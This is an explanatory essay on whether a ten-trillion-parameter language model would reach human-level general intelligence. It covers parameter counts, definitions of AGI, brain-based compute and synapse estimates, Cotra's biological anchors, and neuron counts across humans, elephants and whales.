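# Whether a 10-trillion-parameter language model would reach human-level general intelligence

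## What the claim says, and what parameters and human-level intelligence are

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its predictions depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and developers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters. Some forecasters and AI developers have suggested that a model with around ten trillion parameters could come close to human-level general intelligence, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is the ability to do the range of cognitive tasks that people do, about as well as people do them.

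The claim often rests on a comparison with the brain. A parameter somewhat resembles a synapse, a connection between two nerve cells, because both affect how strongly one unit influences another. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. 张 reported in *从追赶到“摸高”，中国大模型的AGI征途* (2026) that a company representative likened parameters to the nerve connections in a human brain and said that having more of them raises the upper limit of a model's abilities. Moonshot added that its work on K3 had focused on making architecture and training methods work together, rather than on size alone.

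The ten-trillion figure comes up mostly in talk about unreleased models. In August 2026, 凤凰网's *AI竞赛升温* (2026) repeated a leak from an X account claiming that OpenAI had finished the main training of a model code-named Bel, with more than ten trillion parameters, and hoped it might reach the threshold of AGI. Two weeks earlier, 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* had called a rumoured ten-trillion-parameter GPT-6 the start of a new era. MindStudio, a software vendor, associates the same number with Elon Musk's planned Grok 5. Musk wrote in September 2025 that Grok 5 had "a chance of reaching AGI", according to IBTimes UK's *The Holy Grail of AI?* (2025).

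### Parameters, tokens and pretraining

Language models read and predict text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average. Suppose a toy model has to guess the token that follows "bread and", and has only two candidates, "butter" and "water". It has two parameters, one score for each candidate, and both start at 0. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

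p(butter) = e^(score of butter) / (e^(score of butter) + e^(score of water))

With equal scores, each candidate gets 50%. Suppose the training text contains "bread and butter". The loss, which measures how badly the model predicted, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Here that is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The training program works out how the loss would change if each score rose slightly, and moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. These slopes are −0.5 for "butter" and +0.5 for "water", so with a step size of 1 the scores become 0.5 and −0.5. The model now gives "butter" about 73%, and the loss on this example falls to about 0.31. The association is stored in these two numbers, without anyone having written a rule about bread.

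A real model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by parameters and adds up the results. A step that turns 10,000 numbers into 10,000 others needs 10,000 × 10,000 parameters, or 100 million, so the total grows quickly. The model uses the same parameters for all sentences instead of keeping a separate score for every phrase, so adjusting them for one sentence also shifts the predictions for others.

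Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model repeatedly practices predicting the next token in very large amounts of text. Because that text covers so much, *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes next-token prediction as a form of massively multi-task learning. To continue "The Spanish word for cheese is", a model needs some Spanish, while other text requires grammar or common sense. The paper leaves open whether tokens can express everything people know, including intuition, and whether a model can learn about causes as well as correlations this way.

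Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards successful answers. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Further training typically changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so two models of the same size can differ considerably in ability. The values normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

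### Two different machines with ten trillion parameters

Two models with 10 trillion parameters can also differ in how many they use for each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parts, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts to use for each token. Its total parameters are all the parameters it stores, and its active parameters are the smaller number it uses for one token.

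Take an invented example. A model has 400 billion parameters that every token passes through, plus 96 experts of 100 billion each. That makes ten trillion in total. If the router picks two experts per token, the active parameters come to 400 + 200 = 600 billion, or 6% of the total. (Real designs place separate sets of experts in each layer, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

The gap between total and active parameters affects how much computation training takes. A common rule of thumb is about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. On 20 trillion tokens, a dense ten-trillion-parameter model would need about 1.2 × 10^27 operations. The invented mixture would need about 7 × 10^25, some seventeen times fewer, although it also has ten trillion parameters in total. It isn't obvious whether a comparison with the brain should use the total or the active count, and people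 who make the comparison seldom specify. The leak about Bel gave only the total.

Round parameter counts have attracted attention before. Google's Switch Transformer, a 2021 mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, was the first published model above one trillion. *Trillions of Parameters* recounts that milestone and says there is "nothing magical" about the number of zeros.

### What the claim could mean

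Taken literally, the claim is that any language model with ten trillion parameters would be an AGI, whatever its architecture and training text. Few people would defend this explicitly, since a network of that size with random parameters produces gibberish. But the comparison of parameters with synapses comes close to assuming it, because a count of connections contains no information about what a brain has learned. A single ten-trillion-parameter model that fell short of AGI would refute this literal reading.

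A more careful version of the claim is that ten trillion parameters suffice with the best data and training methods now available. A badly trained model of that size would therefore not disprove it. Whether this version is true also depends on the date, because the best methods available in December 2026 are very different from those of 2020. It is also harder to test, because a defender can always blame a disappointing model on its training, so it helps to define good training beforehand. Feng and colleagues describe the reasoning behind this version. Larger models and more data have brought predictable improvements, so further scaling should lead closer to AGI. They caution that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, and that scale alone may not produce some abilities, such as creative thought and ethical reasoning.

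The claim can also be read as a forecast that AGI is likely to arrive when the leading models have about ten trillion parameters. This forecast could come true even if size isn't the cause. As models grow, better algorithms, more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and longer reinforcement learning could produce AGI, even if a much smaller model with the same improvements would have done as well.

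The converse question is whether so many parameters are necessary. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain holds no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information, far fewer than it has synapses, and concludes that an ordinary gaming graphics card would probably be plenty for AGI at human speed. Ten trillion parameters stored at eight bits each take up 80 trillion bits, 800 times that estimate of what the brain holds. Someone who accepts the estimate could still believe that a ten-trillion-parameter model will reach AGI, but would have little reason to think the number itself is significant.

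### What would count as human-level

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can use general knowledge wherever a job would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. Most current definitions concern only what a system can do, not how complex it is, though they differ on which abilities count and how well a system must perform.

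One approach draws on the tests psychologists give to people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of statistical work on ability tests. The list has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10% of a total score.

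Success means scoring 100%, because a high average can hide a missing ability. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have what Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a form of amnesia. This case is realistic because a language model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for memory storage. Critics think that even reporting the total can mislead readers. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still gets nine points for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging treats strength in one ability as making up for the absence of another. A full score is also a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it represents someone who has mastered every domain tested,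 which most people with a college degree have not.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring ten somewhat different faculties instead of setting a single pass mark. The faculties include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). AI systems would take the same tests as a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system above the human median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost everyone in it. A ten-trillion-parameter model could therefore be "human-level" by the median and still fall well short of the best people, so forecasters have to specify which standard they mean.

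Other definitions are based on work. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This leaves open whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, and whether physical work counts. If it does, a model confined to text and screens might fall short of the definition however well it reasons.

A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. It could pass every test in the Hendrycks framework and still lack the specialised know-how that many jobs require; Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Conversely, a system with no lasting memory could do a large share of office work by keeping notes and rereading them. The definitions also differ on autonomy. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the psychometric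 definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves unclear whether performing well in response to a prompt is enough, whereas OpenAI's wording includes autonomy. Profit is also a poor measure of general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered treating $100 billion in profit as the mark of AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

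Company leaders often use the term AGI more loosely. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced an "AGI era" at the same launch. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that Huang had also declared this in March, citing the popularity of AI agents. In August Huang had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI was already here for certain tasks, which drops the requirement that the intelligence be general. If a model counts as AGI whenever it is impressive and a prominent person calls it AGI, the claim about ten trillion parameters could hardly turn out false.

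Anyone applying these definitions must also choose whether to test the model alone or the whole system around it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence people attribute to a model then depends partly on the software around it. A ten-trillion-parameter model might pass with search tools and stored notes but fail without them, and it is debatable whether that result would confirm a claim about parameters.

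### The opposing view

Critics of the claim answer that brain size alone does not explain human intelligence. A human brain spends many years learning before it can do an adult's work, and much of what it learns is cumulative culture, the knowledge and skills that people have passed on and improved over generations until no one person could have invented them. *10T vs 100T parameter sparse MoE's* (2025), a blog post, accepts the comparison between parameters and the brain but also stresses learning. It describes the brain as a larger mixture of experts whose pretraining is decades of experience, followed by university and then feedback on the job.

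This view contradicts the claim that size is enough, whatever else the developers do. It is easier to reconcile with the claim that size combined with the best current training is enough, because the text that language models learn from is a product of cumulative culture.

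## The human brain as a yardstick for model size

*Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) assumes, for the sake of argument, that scale is all AGI requires. It suggests that 10 to 100 trillion parameters might be enough, though it stresses how uncertain this is. The top of that range happens to match the usual estimate of the number of synapses in a human brain, which makes the ten-trillion figure look less arbitrary. But how ten trillion parameters compare with a brain depends on what one counts, and published methods put the human equivalent anywhere from under a billion parameters to millions of trillions.

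### Neurons and synapses

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A Brazilian team that included Suzana Herculano-Houzel arrived at this number in 2009 by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the resulting liquid. Researchers estimate the number of synapses by counting them in small samples of tissue and multiplying up, and these totals vary more. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives a range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, citing Bartol et al. (2015) and Drachman (2005).

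The human brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. If one parameter is equivalent to one synapse, a 10-trillion-parameter model has between a hundredth and a tenth as many connections as the brain. This simplest version of the comparison counts against the claim that such a model would reach human-level general intelligence.

The upper estimate of 10^15 may be too high. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, prefers 10^14. Byrnes traces the higher figure partly to a calculation that gave every neuron the thousands of synapses typical of pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex. But about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are granule cells, which receive only four or five connections each.

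The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. If each has 1,000 synapses, which is low but not absurd, the cortex has 16 trillion synapses, and a ten-trillion-parameter model has more than half as many parameters. If each has 10,000, the cortex has 160 trillion synapses, and the model has one-sixteenth as many parameters. The claim that such a model is roughly brain-sized therefore depends on choosing the low estimate.

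### The language areas alone

A language model doesn't regulate a heartbeat or control movement, so perhaps it should be compared only with the parts of the brain that handle language. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the classic centres for producing and understanding speech, take up a few percent of the cortex. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, they would have some 400 to 700 billion synapses, or nearly a trillion if their share of the cortex is as high as 6%. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters in 2022. By this measure, language models reached human size years ago, and ten trillion parameters would be 14 to 25 times the estimate of 400 to 700 billion.

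This result also depends on the low figure for synapses per neuron. If the cortex has 10^14 synapses, 6% of it has six trillion, which is not far from ten trillion. And people use much more of the brain than these two areas when they talk. Remembering what someone said last week or planning an argument involves other regions, and a general intelligence would need both abilities.

Hearing offers a check on the method. The auditory cortex makes up about 7% of the cortex, so at 1,000 synapses per neuron it has roughly a trillion synapses. OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper has fewer than two billion parameters and transcribes clear speech about as well as people do. Perhaps the brain uses more synapses than it needs, or perhaps the auditory cortex does much that Whisper can't, such as locating a sound or recognising a friend's footsteps. Either way, the region's synapse count was a poor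 guide to the number of parameters needed for transcription.

### Stored information

Another approach is to compare how much information the connections store. Byrnes worked backwards from GPT-3 to estimate that everything a person has learned amounts to 100 billion bits. GPT-3 might compress to 100 gigabytes, and Byrnes guesses that it would contain about 100 times as much about things like grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects as any one person knows. One person's knowledge of that kind would then take up a gigabyte, or roughly 10 billion bits. The regions that store it make up at least a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold up to about ten times as much. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would reach a similar total, and Byrnes suspects that even this rate is too high.

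Two groups have measured how much information a language model's parameters can hold. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and tested which facts the models could reproduce. With enough repetition, the models stored about two bits per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models came close to this while using less than a tenth of their parameters for each token, so the total parameter count matters more for storage than the active count. John Morris and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. They measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

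At these rates a ten-trillion-parameter model could hold 20 to 36 trillion bits, which is 200 to 360 times Byrnes's figure for a person. But in June 2024 Byrnes added a correction. A reader had pointed to people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Even well compressed, those books might take up three gigabytes, and Peek also memorised phone books, which compress badly. Byrnes now feels more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes, or about a trillion bits. That cuts the model's advantage to between 20 and 36 times. (The 800-fold gap that results from counting eight bits of storage per parameter likewise falls to 80.)

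It's still a large advantage, but the estimate assumes that a language model of 2022 already contained what a person needs to know to use language. A sceptic who thinks that GPT-3 lacked much of human understanding because it was too small has no reason to accept the figure.

Byrnes's second correction, which matters more for model size, distinguishes the useful information a system has stored from its capacity to store information. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of possible explanations, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one. That takes far more room than the beliefs the learner ends up with. Byrnes thinks this explains why developers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one. If so, the amount an adult knows is a much better guide to how small a finished model could be than to how large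 the model has to be while it learns.

Although a ten-trillion-parameter model can hold far more information than a person appears to know, it can hold far less than a person's synapses could in principle. Bartol and colleagues found that synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough to store 4.7 bits each. If human synapses are similar, 10^14 of them could hold 470 trillion bits, about 13 to 24 times the model's capacity.

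Byrnes suggests that a brain needs so many synapses to store so little partly because synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. The brain also can't easily reuse in one place what it has learned in another. An image-recognition network can apply the same few edge-detecting parameters to every part of a picture, whereas each small patch of visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately. Surplus synapses may also help a brain learn from less data and cope with cells that misfire or die. Byrnes still has some doubt about this, and lists the possibility that synapses are the right thing to count after all, and that an AGI will need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory, as one way the argument could be badly wrong. Ten trillion parameters at eight bits each take up ten terabytes, the bottom of that range.

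Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that the brain has 100 trillion connections while large language models had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that the models might have a better learning algorithm than people do. Taken at face value, his numbers mean that a model holds tens of thousands of times more knowledge per connection than a brain does. On that view, ten trillion parameters would be far more than a human-level system needs to hold its knowledge.

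The "knowledge" here is mostly the kind that people write down, which favours the model. A model also sees far more text, which must account for some of its extra knowledge per connection. Somebody who read 250 words a minute without a break for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about twenty times as many. Knowing more facts doesn't make a system better at everything. Byrnes, who also thinks that 100 trillion parameters would be excessive, says that people's main advantage over AI is working out how to do things they don't yet know how to do. Nobody has measured how much of that ability a brain gets per synapse.

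### The brain's processing speed

In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain. One of his methods counts the brief electrical pulses, called spikes, that neurons send through their synapses. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 of these events per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. His other methods use the brain's energy consumption, the communication between its parts, and the computing power needed to imitate regions whose function is well understood. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) summarises the four methods as spanning 10^15 to 10^21 operations per second.

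The range is wide because people disagree about which biological events count as computation. Sharma explains that counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives a low figure. Including the processing inside a neuron's branches, and then the slower chemical signals, raises the figure by orders of magnitude. Sharma settles on 10^16 and warns that it could be off by a factor of ten either way.

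Byrnes argues for a lower figure, calling 10^14 a very conservative upper bound for running an AGI. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps, or it can get the same answer by simulating every transistor in a calculator chip, which takes vastly more computation. Byrnes argues that copying each synapse's activity would be like simulating the chip, and that an engineer who understood the brain's methods could presumably write a more direct program. That is plausible, but nobody yet understands those methods well enough to write such a program, so the size of the saving is a guess.

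Converting any of these figures into a model size also requires choosing how fast the model runs. A dense model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token. At ten tokens per second, roughly three times the speed of speech, a dense model with ten trillion parameters performs 2 × 10^14 operations per second, near the lower end of Carlsmith's range. The amount of processing depends on active rather than total parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size with 600 billion active parameters performs only about 10^13 operations per second, at the bottom of the range.

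### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to build a complete forecast from comparisons with the brain. Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, meaning one that could change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It used several biological comparisons, called anchors, because no single one seemed trustworthy.

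The central anchors treat the model as an artificial neural network that does about as much computing as a brain. As Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recount, Cotra began with 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second and performing one operation each time. That makes 10^15 operations per second, which Cotra raised to 10^16 as an allowance. Existing neural networks did about 30 operations per parameter per second, so 10^16 operations per second correspond to roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters, or 300 trillion. Cotra treated these quantities as probability distributions covering many orders of magnitude, so 300 trillion was the median of a very broad range. A ten-trillion-parameter model would be about a thirtieth of the median size.

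Cotra then used a scaling law to estimate how much data a network of a given size needs. The estimate depended heavily on what the report called the horizon, which is how long a model has to act before its performance can be scored. The horizon is a moment for predicting a word but might be years for running a company. Depending on the horizon, the median estimates for training ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, so the same number of parameters could need ten million times more training.

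Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* describes another anchor, which sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in human DNA. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, which gives 750 million parameters. The reasoning is that evolution searched through possible genomes until it found one that builds a brain able to learn, and a developer might similarly search for a compact learning program. Such a model would still do as much computing per second as a brain, by reusing its few parameters. Training it would require very long horizons, since evolution tests a genome over a whole life. A single report thus contains parameter counts based on human biology that differ by a factor of 400,000.

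The remaining anchors do not use parameter counts. One sets training computation equal to the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and another to the computation all animal brains performed during evolution. Cotra took a weighted average of all the anchors and compared it with the computing power developers would be able to afford. The resulting forecast for transformative AI centred on the 2050s.

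In 2022 Cotra brought the forecast forward to 2040. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the original error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, which was based mainly on one paper about image recognition. Later data suggested that efficiency was tripling each year, which over five years gives a 243-fold gain instead of a fourfold one. Together with faster growth in the computing power used for training, this threw the forecast off by decades.

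Alexander defends the anchors themselves, arguing that dropping all of them except the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computation AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who has praised Cotra's model, improved on it mainly by replacing its biological figures with other estimates.

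Whoever is right about the anchors, the yearly tripling in efficiency is a problem for any fixed parameter target. Cotra's figure of 300 trillion parameters is for a model built with the methods of 2020. If the same ability takes a third as much computation each year as it did the year before, part of the saving could come from using fewer parameters, but the annual figure doesn't measure how much.

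### Arguments for a much larger number

Several researchers think that all these conversions underestimate the neuron. An artificial neuron just applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs. To test how far a real neuron departs from this, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the spikes of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a much shallower network was enough, which suggests that the receptor accounts for much of the neuron's complexity.

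Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that imitating one biological neuron took about 1,000 artificial neurons and hundreds of thousands of parameters. At 100,000 parameters per neuron, a ten-trillion-parameter model could imitate about 100 million neurons, roughly as many as a mouse has. Imitating a whole human brain at the same rate would take 8,600 trillion parameters.

But most of those parameters describe how a pyramidal neuron works in general, and a simulator could presumably share them among neurons of the same type instead of learning them billions of times. The calculator objection also applies, because the experiment measured how hard it is to imitate a neuron's exact output, and much of that output may not matter for thinking. Still, the experiment does show that a synapse in a branching neuron can have effects that a single parameter can't reproduce.

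Allyn-Feuer and Sanders build a larger critique on this result. They raise Cotra's estimate of brain computation by a factor of about 1,000 to account for the complexity of neurons, then by another factor of 100 because a neuron is constantly computing whether to fire, not just when it fires. They compare counting only the spikes to measuring the size of a computer file by counting the ones and ignoring the zeros. Their estimate is 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. The table converts this and the earlier estimates into parameters, again at ten tokens per second.

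| Estimate | Operations per second | Dense model of equal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's synapse method, low end | 10^13 | 500 billion parameters |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10^14 | 5 trillion |
| Sharma, central value | 10^16 | 500 trillion |
| Carlsmith's synapse method, high end | 10^17 | 5,000 trillion |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | 5 to 50 million trillion |

The last row is at least 500,000 times ten trillion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow that an AGI might not need that much, since it could differ from a brain as an aeroplane differs from a bird. They give an 80% chance that its needs will fall within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. The bottom of that interval is 10^16, the same as Sharma's central value. Progress since 2023 makes it look less likely that intellectual work requires the upper part. Alexander wrote in early 2026 that AI systems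 could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were moving through tasks that take hours, and were about to reach tasks that take a full day. A dense ten-trillion-parameter model producing 100 tokens per second would use only one fifty-thousandth of 10^20 operations per second. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were asking about a more demanding standard, AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less.

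In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the brain's 10^14 synapses and note that biological neurons behave in much more complex ways than artificial ones. They therefore think it reasonable to hypothesise that human-level intelligence may need 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21. Ten trillion parameters would be 1% of the lowest of these figures.

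They also don't claim to know whether future AI will need such large models. The paper proposes new hardware in which a trained network's parameters would be built permanently into the structure of a block of glass or some other material. The comparison with the brain is one of three reasons they give for wanting machines that can run very large models. Another is that people would probably run such models if they could. As evidence about AGI, the argument adds little to the synapse count. It multiplies 10^14 by an allowance for complexity that nobody has measured, so the answer can range over six orders of magnitude.

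### What a working brain proves

The human brain has around 10^14 synapses, so a network of that size can be enough for human intelligence. But we know this only for a network that learns as a brain does, with the structure it inherits, a body to act with and some twenty years of upbringing. A language model with a better way of learning might need fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, and one that lacks something essential might not reach human-level intelligence at any size.

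A language model with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses could still reach human level if it used its parameters more effectively than the brain uses its synapses. Ten trillion parameters is 90 to 99% below the brain's synapse count, but that shortfall doesn't refute the claim that a model of that size would reach human level. A badly trained model, however, could fall short even with 10^14 parameters.

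For a ten-trillion-parameter model to equal a brain, each parameter has to match 10 synapses on the lower synapse count and 100 on the upper one. This seems easy for remembering written facts, if Hinton is roughly right. It looks out of reach for imitating what happens inside a pyramidal neuron, since that takes more than one parameter per synapse. General intelligence presumably depends on abilities between these two, such as learning a new skill from a handful of examples, and there is no agreed ratio of synapses to parameters for those. I expect the ratio to vary from one ability to another, and to change whenever someone improves the training method.

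Brain development is another reason to distrust synapse counts. Young children have considerably more synapses than adults because the brain removes many as it matures. Between the ages of ten and twenty, people lose synapses while learning algebra, how to live with others, and perhaps a trade. Some animals also have larger brains than ours but have produced nothing like human science or technology.

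## Elephants, whales and Neanderthals: what brain size explains

An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, and a blue whale's more than four times as much. Neither animal is more intelligent than we are, so a bigger network is not always a smarter one. Biologists who want to keep some link between size and intelligence have tried adjusting brain weight for body size, or counting neurons instead of weighing tissue.

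### Brain size relative to body size

The encephalization quotient, or EQ, is a species' actual brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its body mass. Harry Jerison, the psychologist who popularized the measure in 1973, set the expected mass at 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3), with both masses in grams. By this formula, a 65-kilogram person should have a brain of about 194 grams. A typical adult brain weighs around 1,350 grams, so the human EQ is about 7, the highest of any mammal. A chimpanzee's is a little over 2. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) gives the African elephant an EQ of 1.3, similar to a camel's or a squirrel's, while *Aging*, a review of what elephants can teach about aging, gives elephants 2.0.

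EQ is based on the idea that a larger body needs more brain to run it, so intelligence depends on how much brain is left over. Neuron counts give this idea little support. The elephant that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues examined had 0.7 billion neurons outside the cortex and the cerebellum (a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement). A person has the same number in the same parts of the brain, though the elephant's body is some seventy times as heavy.

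EQ also ranks some animals wrongly: capuchin monkeys have much higher EQs than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests. EQ also depends on which species are used to calculate the expected brain size. The human brain is seven times the size expected for a mammal and three times that expected for a monkey or ape. But Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that it is only 10% off the trend in a sample of primates without the great apes. She suggests that gorillas and orangutans have unusually large bodies, rather than humans having unusually large brains. She also cites a 2007 analysis by Robert Deaner and colleagues, which found that brain size alone predicts the abilities of non-human primates better than EQ does.

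### Counting neurons

Before 2009 nobody had directly counted the neurons in a whole human brain. Textbooks gave 100 billion, but when Herculano-Houzel and a colleague asked senior neuroscientists in 2007 for the original source of that number, none could cite one.

The older way to count neurons is stereology. Researchers cut a brain into thin slices, count the neurons inside small frames placed at random on some of the slices, and scale the count up to the volume of the whole brain. The newer way is the isotropic fractionator, the dissolving method behind the figure of 86 billion. As Herculano-Houzel explained to Muehlhauser (2014), in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, every brain cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei in the liquid gives the number of cells. An antibody that sticks to the protein NeuN then shows which nuclei came from neurons. If each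 millilitre contains a million nuclei, the liquid fills 200 millilitres and a tenth of the nuclei carry the marker, the tissue had 20 million neurons.

Dissolving the tissue avoids the problem that cells are much denser in some parts of a brain than in others, but it destroys all information about where the cells were. In *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014) used two versions of the fractionator on one half of a chimpanzee's visual cortex and stereology on the other half, and got similar results.

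The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its fame suggests, because it comes from the brains of only four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that with so few brains the true average could lie between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches Goriely's. Those five brains showed no clear relation between weight and neuron number, and the second-lightest had the most neurons. Roberto Lent, who helped develop the method, defended the original figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), stressing how hard it is to obtain suitable human brains. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. This uncertainty matters little when comparing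 humans with macaques, which have 1.7 billion cortical neurons, but it matters more when comparing humans with chimpanzees.

### The elephant's cerebellum

Herculano-Houzel found 257 billion neurons in the elephant brain, three times as many as in the human brain, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while the elephant has 45. Its cortex weighs more than twice as much as ours but contains only 5.6 billion neurons, a third of the human number.

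The most likely use for the extra cells is controlling the trunk, which has about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle fibre. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* reports that African elephants, which can pinch objects between two "fingers" at the tip of the trunk, have a cerebellum about 15% larger for their brain size than Asian elephants, which wrap the trunk around things. Another possible use is low-frequency communication.

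After this result, Herculano-Houzel concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex limits an animal's abilities, provided the cerebellum has enough neurons to support it. Ranking animals by cortical neurons puts people first, great apes next and elephants just behind them, which seems about right. But she had previously proposed that ability follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, and changed the measure because elephants have far more of these than people do. A fairer test of the new measure needed another animal with a very large brain.

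### Two counts of the whale cortex

Whales provided that test, and the two counting methods gave opposite results. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues used stereology on ten long-finned pilot whales, a large species of dolphin. They estimated 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex, which is about twice the human number by the same method. They pointed out that if the cortical neuron count determines ability, pilot whales should be cognitively superior to people. Nobody has tested pilot whales' cognitive abilities, but nothing known about other dolphins suggests that they surpass ours.

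In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used the fractionator to count cells in half of a minke whale's brain. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, whereas an earlier stereological study of the same species had estimated 12.8 billion. They predict that a pilot whale has only about 3 billion.

| Species | Brain mass | All neurons | Cortical neurons |
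|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | about 30 billion (predicted) | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion (fractionator) or 12.8 billion (stereology) |
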